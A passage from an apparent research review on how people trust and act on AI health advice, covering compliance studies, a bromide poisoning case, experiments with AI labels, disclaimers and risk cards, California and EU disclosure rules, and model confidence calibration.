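| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Fewer chatbot users than search engine users followed the advice they found, which Yun and Bickmore interpret as caution. But fewer of them checked the advice too, which doesn't suggest caution. People also use search engines far more often, so they have had more chances in a year to follow or check what they found there. With 63 chatbot users, the true share who followed the advice could easily be anywhere from 36% to 61%. A third of them had asked about diet and a third about fitness, so for many people following the advice may have meant eating a different breakfast rather than stopping a medicine.

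People seem more willing to act on a chatbot's advice after a longer conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was 73% among those who had chosen health.

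These rates are less alarming than they sound, because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of them may have tried an easy suggestion, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore more informative than the rate of about 75%.

More worryingly, people seemed no more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used LLMs to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no clear relationship between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. Even among participants who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. However, few conversations involved high stakes, and people with severe problems may have received different advice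 from people with mild ones.

When GPT-4o had access to personal details, such as a participant's age and answers to earlier questions, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The researchers assigned this access at random, so the difference is good evidence of a small effect. The effect may be larger for products that can read a user's medical records, which hold much more about the person than a short questionnaire does.

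The experiment does not measure overreliance, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one harmful message. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

These rates of following advice can be consistent with the Oxford trial, in which participants dropped about half of the models' correct suggestions, because the two studies measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues' participants could say yes if they had acted on any advice from a 20-minute conversation, while the Oxford participants had to pick the right condition from several. People can be very willing to follow a chatbot and still follow the wrong part of its advice.

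People may also be less willing to follow advice when doing so means giving something up. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked participants to decide on a real charitable donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ across the three groups. Giving to charity is not much like treating an illness, where people usually want help with the decision. Still, the result is a reason to treat self-reported compliance with caution.

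### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Three months later he came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

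The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for a question about cleaning. It could have been the same kind of failure as the headache reply, in which a missing detail made the advice dangerous and the reply included no question about it.

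This case shows that a person can poison himself after consulting a chatbot and go months without realising the cause. It does not show that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, or that he would not have found the idea elsewhere. It also cannot show how often such things happen, because a case report does not count the people who asked similar questions and came to no harm. The same applies to the many stories of patients whose chatbot found a diagnosis that their doctors had missed. Published cases could also understate the problem, since doctors usually learn that a chatbot was involved only if the patient mentions it.

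## Does labelling advice as AI-generated help?

Labelling medical advice as AI-generated tends to make people trust it slightly less, if they notice the label. This doesn't necessarily help them. The four research teams that have tested such labels since 2024 used advice that was accurate or that they had screened beforehand, so any trust people lost was in good advice. There are still good reasons to require labels, but they have more to do with honesty than accuracy.

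### Identical advice from a doctor or a chatbot

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which everyone read the same advice and only the stated author changed. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. The researchers told a third of them that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together. The third description was true, because ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had drafted the answers and a physician had edited and checked them.

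The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Those who saw the AI label rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than those who saw the doctor label. The figures for the mixed label were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.26. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the doctor label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

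The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. Participants also reported how willing they would be to follow the advice, and their willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor. Because the advice was sound, this drop is a shift towards underreliance.

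The labels had a less clear effect on participants' behaviour. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. With the doctor label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the mixed label. Neither the AI label nor the mixed label differed significantly from the doctor label. People can evidently rate a source lower and still want to try it. But saving a link takes much less commitment than taking a tablet, and the participants were judging advice meant for somebody else.

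### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

A label may matter less than whether the advice is what people expect to hear. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this in July 2025 with 1,502 American adults. Each participant read advice to fictional patients that was attributed to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

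In two of the scenarios, the advice was either intuitive or counterintuitive, but accurate in both cases. A patient who wanted to lower their cholesterol was told either to cut down on saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. A patient with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care or to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The average ratings were:

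| | Credibility (of 5) | Patient should follow it (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

In Landrum and colleagues' study, a human source raised credibility ratings by 0.32 to 0.40 points and intuitive advice raised them by 0.34, so the two mattered about equally. Intuitiveness mattered more for ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice, raising them by 0.28 points, compared with about 0.15 for a human source. Only the second result supports their conclusion that the message matters more than the source.

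Counterintuitive advice lost more credibility in the chest pain scenario (0.48 points) than in the cholesterol one (0.20). The reassurance about chest pain was correct, but readers who cannot check such an answer have good reason to be wary of it. They would probably be just as wary if it came from a doctor, since the loss of credibility did not depend significantly on the source.

The "AI nurse" supposedly had medical training, but people rated it no more credible than ChatGPT on average. However, people who were sceptical of conventional medicine, agreeing with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", tended to rate the nurse as more competent than other people did. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was none for ChatGPT.

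Most sceptics probably still considered the human nurse more competent than the machine. A rough calculation from the published model suggests that a person would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average to consider the two equally competent. The analysis was also exploratory, so another study should confirm the pattern before anyone designs a health service around it. If the pattern is real, the same label attracts some readers and puts off others, regardless of what the answer says.

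### When readers miss the label

These experiments excluded participants who could not correctly identify the source on the label. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second experiment for naming the wrong source, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not identify theirs. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a belief about the author, but it overstates a label's effect in practice if many people miss the label.

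*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered German experiment. It analysed responses from 774 adults who had each read one short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts in September 2024, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. For about half of the participants, a sentence below the text named ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, as its author. The others saw no source.

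The note had no significant effect on any rating. Average trustworthiness was 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, and intention to act on the information was 4.38 with the note and 4.47 without it. When the researchers asked afterwards, only 41.5% of those shown the note said the text had named a source, and only 35% correctly said it was AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the source correctly.

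This result is compatible with the British one. If an AI label lowers trust by 0.28 standard deviations among people who notice it, and four in ten notice, the average effect would be about 0.11. König and colleagues measured 0.14, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.28. The comparison is loose, because their control group saw no source, while Reis and colleagues' control group saw a doctor named as the source, and people may not assume that an unsigned text about snacks comes from a doctor. Even the Germans who noticed the note did not trust the text significantly less.

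Labels also get lost when people pass advice on. The researchers asked participants to write a WhatsApp message to a friend summarising what they had read. Of the 569 who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. Only about half of the 569 had been shown the label, but no more than about 6% of that group can have mentioned AI. A person who hears about a supplement from a friend may therefore not know that the advice came from a chatbot.

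### True and false labels

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the label from that of the text by varying both. They took 75 health questions with answers by professionals, and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. They then labelled each answer as coming from either human professionals or AI, whether or not this was true. In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers. In a laboratory, another 40 each read twelve while sensors recorded their eye movements, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. The average trust scores, out of 5, were:

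| Actual author | Label | Survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Human | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professionals | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

Participants trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals', and answers with a human label slightly more than those with an AI label. In the laboratory analysis, the AI label reduced trust in the professionals' answers about as much as in GPT-4's, so participants were reacting to the label itself and not using it to interpret what they read. Most participants were under 35, and older readers might react differently.

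The sensor results are harder to interpret. When the label said AI, participants spent less time looking at the label. In one follow-up comparison they also looked at the text more often, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that they judged the content more carefully. However, the main analysis found no overall effect of the label on how often participants looked at the text. The body signals are even less informative. The researchers interpreted a change in heart rhythm under the AI label as a sign of calm, but a rise in skin temperature as a possible sign of stress. They tested six body signals without correcting for the number of tests, and none correlated significantly with trust.

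A statistical model distinguished high trust from low trust with 73% accuracy using eye movements alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that such signals could one day be used to detect when a reader needs a label. But detecting trust is useful only if the system can also assess whether the answer is trustworthy.

### The same label on right and wrong answers

A chatbot's AI label is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help a user tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. If the label makes people equally less likely to follow both, discernment stays the same, as with the general wariness in the 100-answer example.

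A label can still bring trust closer to the average accuracy of the advice. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's answer for a specialist's may expect too much of it, and learning that a chatbot wrote it can correct that expectation.

A uniform label could do better than this in two ways. One is by making people read more carefully. A reader made suspicious by the label might look for mistakes and find them, and would then reject more wrong answers than right ones. None of the four teams could test this, because they did not use wrong answers. Shekar and colleagues' label experiment did include inaccurate answers, but with about 33 people per label it could easily have missed such an effect. Careful reading would also do little to catch omissions, because the text contains no wrong statement to notice.

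A label could also help readers distinguish between sources. On a forum that mixes doctors' and chatbots' answers, an AI label would be a useful warning if the chatbots were wrong more often than the doctors, but misleading if they were wrong less often. Leading models outscored generalist physicians on the NOHARM benchmark, so a reader who discounts every answer with an AI label may sometimes discount the better one. The label also stays the same as models improve, covering everything from GPT-3 to the best current models. König and colleagues note that it is unclear whether readers should treat such a label as a warning or a seal of quality.

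An experiment to settle whether labelling helps would show people right and wrong answers, with and without the label, and record which ones they acted on. It would need far more than 33 people per group, because the label's effect is small and any difference between its effects on right and wrong answers would be even harder to detect.

### Reasons to label advice anyway

People have an interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a machine, even if knowing does not make them better judges of what it writes. The experiments suggest that some people will reject good advice if it is labelled as AI-generated. But hiding the label to make patients more compliant would be manipulative, and patients who found out might also distrust advice from honest sources. Someone who cares only about health outcomes may still prefer to leave the label off, particularly if the AI is very accurate.

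Labelling also supports consent. A patient who knows that a program is answering can ask for a person instead, or decide not to describe an embarrassing symptom. Patients benefit most from having this choice before the conversation starts, so a notice at the end of an answer is less useful.

The experiments support forbidding false labels more strongly than requiring true ones. In both of Sun and colleagues' studies, participants most trusted answers that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had attributed to professionals. A company could therefore win trust for its chatbot by presenting it as a doctor, without making the advice any more accurate. One participant explained that professionals have "moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation", but a chatbot presented as a doctor has no such obligations, so a reader who trusts it for that reason is misled.

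Landrum and colleagues found that the title "nurse" did not increase trust on average when "AI" came before it. This suggests that the danger lies mainly in hiding that the advice comes from AI.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have disclosure rules in force.

| Rule | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Healthcare providers must disclose AI-generated clinical messages |
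| California AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | AI must not appear to be a licensed health professional |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: marking | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | AI output must carry a machine-readable mark |

AB 489 deals with impersonation. California has long forbidden unlicensed people to call themselves doctors or nurses, but the earlier law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The new law applies to anyone who develops or deploys the AI, and covers both its advertising and how it functions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). A developer whose chatbot introduces itself as a physician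 would therefore break the law even if the advertisements never mentioned a physician. The state's professional licensing boards enforce the law, and the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline among the possible measures.

AB 3030 requires a label, but only when health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), the message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Readers should be less likely to miss it in these positions than below the text, where König and colleagues put theirs. The law does not apply to messages about appointments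 or bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). It also does not cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home, because no clinic is involved.

No notice is needed if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have someone check what the AI writes, which may be good for patients, but patients may never learn that AI wrote the first draft. Clinics may prefer not to tell them, because Reis and colleagues found that people rated advice from a doctor working with AI no higher than advice from AI alone. The Board of Psychology is stricter and requires the professionals it licenses to both review AI-generated material and clearly identify it.

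Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. It also requires labels on some published texts, such as AI-written articles on matters of public interest that no human editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before these duties took effect.

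The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems but not the duty to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI. That duty has applied since 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), which puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The marks are meant for software to read, so lay users will see them only if an app or website displays them.

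The chatbot rule will probably matter least to people who open ChatGPT, since they already know it is an AI. It should matter more in a chat window on a clinic's or insurer's website, where a patient could reasonably assume that a nurse is typing.

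## Do disclaimers and risk warnings help?

Warnings can make people trust AI health advice less, but there is little evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong. In a 2026 experiment with 500 Americans, a set of cards about the risks of LLMs lowered trust more than a one-line disclaimer did, but people who read the cards became no more certain about when to rely on AI. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether the cards improved those decisions. A warning that appears only when the risk is high might work better, if the system can recognise those cases.

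### What chatbots attach to their answers

Chatbots now rarely state that they are not doctors, but they still tell most people to see one.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the first habit in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and put each one to 17 LLMs three times, between February and April 2025. An answer counted as having a disclaimer if the model stated, for example, that it was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. The averages by the models' year were:

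| Year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline was probably less steady than it looks in the table. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In the 2024 group, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged little more than 1% by a rough calculation. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers.

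Disclaimers were less common on topics where a mistake could do the most harm. Across all the models, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health.

The paper also reports that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit its other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type, so the average for the four 2025 models should be about 10%.

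Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, reports far more caution than Sharma and colleagues, mainly because this audit counted advice to see a doctor and theirs did not. On 5 July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered 227 questions that patients with undiagnosed symptoms had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' audit, but 89% of its answers in Reis's audit clearly told the person to see a professional.

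The models gave stronger referrals when a case was more urgent, often telling those patients to seek care immediately. They were worse at recognizing milder cases. GPT-4o, Claude and Grok usually told people to see a professional even when the human raters had judged that online advice would be enough at first. The rating scale places "see a doctor" above "see a doctor if it gets worse", but the second is often better advice for a mild problem. DeepSeek gave clear referrals in only 74% of its answers. Its advice may have been too lax, or it may have suited mild cases better. The ratings, most of which GPT-4o produced, can't show which explanation is right.

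Both audits reached the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed fixed notices on the screen, such as the "AI can make mistakes" line at the bottom of ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a default from the February 2025 version called "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which companies building on OpenAI's models could override. In the Spec's example, someone complains of dizziness. The model should mention possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a clinician, but not diagnose.

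Later that year, rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical advice. OpenAI denied this, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said ChatGPT had never been meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand medical topics.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave wrong medication doses as an example of an error a model might make while carrying out a task. Its suggested remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

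The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes reorganising the guidance around five values, three of which bear directly on medical advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes following professional norms. For a health question, these values favour explaining what the model does not know over giving a stock line about being an AI.

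OpenAI's similar aims for health answers include recognising when the model needs more context, explaining uncertainty, and helping people understand when to seek care, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. None of these would count as a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' audit.

The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec may not change much for users. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in practice. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

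### Risk cards against a one-line disclaimer

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual disclaimer. They recruited 500 American adults online. A control group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs.

Each card contained the name of a risk, a brief explanation, an example health conversation and a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user mentioned starting a family with "my partner", and the chatbot assumed that the partner was a husband. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card, then say how important the risk was and whether they had already known about it.

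The researchers made four versions of the cards. Two drew on a general list of LLM risks and two on a list of risks specific to health. One version of each kind began with extra cards explaining how LLMs work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that their claims are hard to trace to a source.

Everyone then went through the same five conversations in a simulated chatbot, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. GPT-5.2 generated the answers. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

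| | One-line disclaimer | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (of 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use AI (of 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust in AI by 0.45 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw only the disclaimer would trust AI more than a random person who saw the cards about 62% of the time. The cards made people think less of AI's competence and honesty, and made them less willing to share information with it or follow its advice.

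Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Both kinds used health conversations as examples, so the difference must have come from the risks the cards covered and how they described them. Explaining how LLMs work also seemed to lower trust slightly, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

The small drop in confidence was also not significant. Zhou and colleagues had expected confidence to rise, because people who understand the risks should find it easier to judge when AI is suitable. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

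Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the one-line disclaimer has any effect. It may also exaggerate how well the cards would work in a real product. Participants rated their trust soon after reading several examples of bad chatbot answers, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A user with a sore throat is unlikely to read a series of cards before asking a question. Nobody knows how long the effect would last.

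### Who changed, and for which questions

The cards changed trust most among people who knew least about AI. Zhou and colleagues measured this knowledge with two test questions. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with low scores trusted AI the most and were the most confident about when to use it. Among those who read the cards, low scorers' trust was closer to that of better-informed people. The cards made only better-informed people more confident about when to use AI, and they made people who dislike analytical thinking less confident.

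These differences need confirming in another study. Three of the ten such comparisons reported were significant, but only the link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cards can correct misplaced trust. This assumes that the better-informed people's level of trust was about right, but knowing how an LLM works is different from knowing how often its health advice is correct. The researchers did not have clinicians check the GPT-5.2 answers. Without a measure of accuracy, there is no way to tell whether a trust score of 3.13 is too high or 2.73 is too low.

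They also treat the loss of confidence among less analytical people as a possible harm, but it may be an improvement if those people had been too sure of themselves. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, access to AI stopped many people from admitting they did not know an answer, so a little doubt could be useful.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and a traditional web search for each kind of task. Compared with the disclaimer alone, the cards shifted their preferences towards search by these amounts:

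| Task | Shift in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a condition or impairment | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic mental health support | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | 0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | 0.596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the LLM in every group. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, so warnings about factual errors matter little to them. The shift for mental health support was not statistically significant, but the estimate was nearly as large as the two significant ones, so the cards may have worked about equally well for all three tasks.

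People who turn to search do not necessarily get better information, because the researchers counted Reddit and YouTube as search. In the Oxford trial, people who searched were better at naming conditions than chatbot users, but the chatbots were 2024 models.

### What people do after a warning

Zhou and colleagues measured the attitudes of trust, comfort and confidence but did not measure reliance. Their participants never had to decide whether to follow an answer that could be right or wrong. The lower trust could therefore mean less overreliance, more underreliance or both.

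The participants' comments give some reason to expect both. One wrote that "AI can not be trusted", a belief that would lead a person to reject good answers as well as bad ones. Another admitted thinking that some of the replies on the cards were fine until reading the explanation of the problem. The cards taught this person about those replies, but a new wrong answer would come without an explanation.

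Other experiments provide some evidence about behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which disclaimers that stayed on screen reduced overreliance, although such effects varied by task and user. Denecke and Gabarron's survey could not isolate the effect of disclaimers on whether people would seek a second opinion. Jones and colleagues warned every participant that the adviser might sometimes be wrong, yet many of those who got no feedback still followed an AI that had always been wrong. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have had some effect.

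More specific warnings can change the treatment patients receive. In the Sichuan hospital trial, patients offered a chatbot that often warned about drugs left with fewer prescriptions. It is unclear whether this was good for them.

### Why people may ignore a general warning or avoid AI altogether

A disclaimer that appears on every answer, like an AI label, can't show which answers are wrong. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 disclaimers appear beside a right answer. When regular users see the warning, usually nothing goes wrong, so it is fairly reasonable for them to learn to ignore it.

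A stronger general warning is harder to ignore, but it may put people off altogether. The Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, distinguishes how serious people think a threat is from whether they think they can do anything useful about it. People who see a serious threat but no good response tend to avoid the subject instead of dealing with the danger. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages were generally effective, but more so when they also told people how to respond.

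Someone who accepts a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong, whereas a smoker who accepts a health warning knows they should stop. A lay user told to "check important information" may not know which part is important or where to check it. Giving up the chatbot is simpler, but the user would also lose its correct answers.

### Warnings only when the risk is high

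The alternative is to show a warning only where it is most needed. As an invented example, suppose people normally follow 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a warning on any answer, right or wrong, halves the chance that they follow it.

| Answers that carry the warning | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
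| All | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| A random 20% | 81% | 72% | 9 points |
| 20% of right ones and 80% of wrong ones | 81% | 48% | 33 points |

In the last row, people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones entirely because the warning appears mostly on wrong answers. Showing fewer warnings is not enough by itself, since in the third row the warning is equally rare on right and wrong answers, and people do slightly worse than with no warning.

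Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to how serious the case is, how much harm an error could do and how likely the user is to misunderstand. But they also want a disclaimer on every medical answer, which would bring back the problem of people learning to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues propose matching warnings to the task, since the risks of a medication question differ from those of a chat about loneliness.

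It is easier to detect that a case is serious than that the chatbot's answer is wrong. The user's question usually shows whether it concerns a drug dose or chest pain, and the models in the Reis audit already adjusted their referrals to urgency. But the chatbot may be right in a serious case. If it correctly tells someone with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance, adding "AI can make mistakes" could make them hesitate. Warnings in an emergency should therefore make users question reassurance without discouraging them from getting help.

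Selective warnings also fail when the system misses the danger, as ChatGPT Health did when normal lab results made its crisis banner disappear. Users who have learned to expect a warning in dangerous cases may think they are safe when none appears, so a missed warning can do more harm than it would in a product that never gives any.

A warning that names the symptoms that would change the advice avoids part of this problem, because the user can check for them. For example, when GPT-4o recommended rest and painkillers for the headache in the Oxford trial, it could have added that a sudden start or a stiff neck meant going to an emergency department immediately. The user would then have known what to do, even if the chatbot had not detected that its main answer was wrong.

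## Do stated uncertainty, explanations and sources help?

Stated uncertainty and sources can help people reject wrong answers without rejecting many right ones, but the gains so far are modest and seem to come largely from people checking the answers. Explanations mainly make an answer more convincing, whether or not it is right. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, all three can vary from one answer to the next, so in principle they could help users decide which answers to doubt. But the uncertainty a model states only partly matches its errors, a model can produce a good explanation for a wrong answer, and many people never open a link.

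### What a flag on doubtful answers could achieve

Suppose again that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and that users follow 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Now suppose it flags some answers as uncertain, and users follow none of the flagged answers.

| Answers flagged | Harmful acts averted | Good acts lost | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
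| 20% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones | 2.4 | 15.3 | 8 points |
| 10% of right ones and 60% of wrong ones | 7.2 | 7.7 | 49 points |

In the last row, the chatbot flags 9 of the 15 wrong answers, which prevents about 7 harmful acts because users would have followed about 7 of those answers. It also flags 8.5 of the 85 right answers, which prevents about 8 good acts. The flags are worthwhile if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right answer does good. Flagging right and wrong answers at the same rate does about as badly as general wariness.

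More accurate models again make the trade-off worse. With 5 wrong answers in 100, the better flags prevent about 2 harmful acts but also about 9 good ones. Users would lose far fewer good acts if they checked flagged answers instead of dropping them, because checking would confirm most of the right answers.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A chatbot needs some measure of its confidence to flag doubtful answers. Model calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and 40 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Researchers usually sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is called the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated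 model.

Like a user's trust, a model's confidence can match its average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

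In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reached 0.79 at best on medical questions. At an AUC of 0.79, a flag that wrongly marked 10% of right answers would catch about 44% of wrong ones, by a rough calculation that assumes confidence scores follow bell curves. Catching 60%, as in the example above, would take an AUC of about 0.86, just above the 0.70 to 0.85 range.

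Withholding doubtful answers to reduce errors can also remove many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have discarded about 28%.

Yona and colleagues propose that models should hedge instead of withholding answers. An answer would be marked as uncertain whenever asking again would probably produce a conflicting one. They argue that this removes the trade-off, because users keep the right answers and learn which answers are doubtful. But that works only if users check hedged answers. Users who discard them lose the same right answers as they would if the model withheld them. Hedging would also miss wrong answers that a model gives every time. Yona and colleagues accept this, and call such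 errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

### How well newer models report confidence on medical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them report their confidence in each answer. Only GPT-5, released in 2025, was well calibrated. It answered 82% to 84% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence was slightly below its accuracy. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models.

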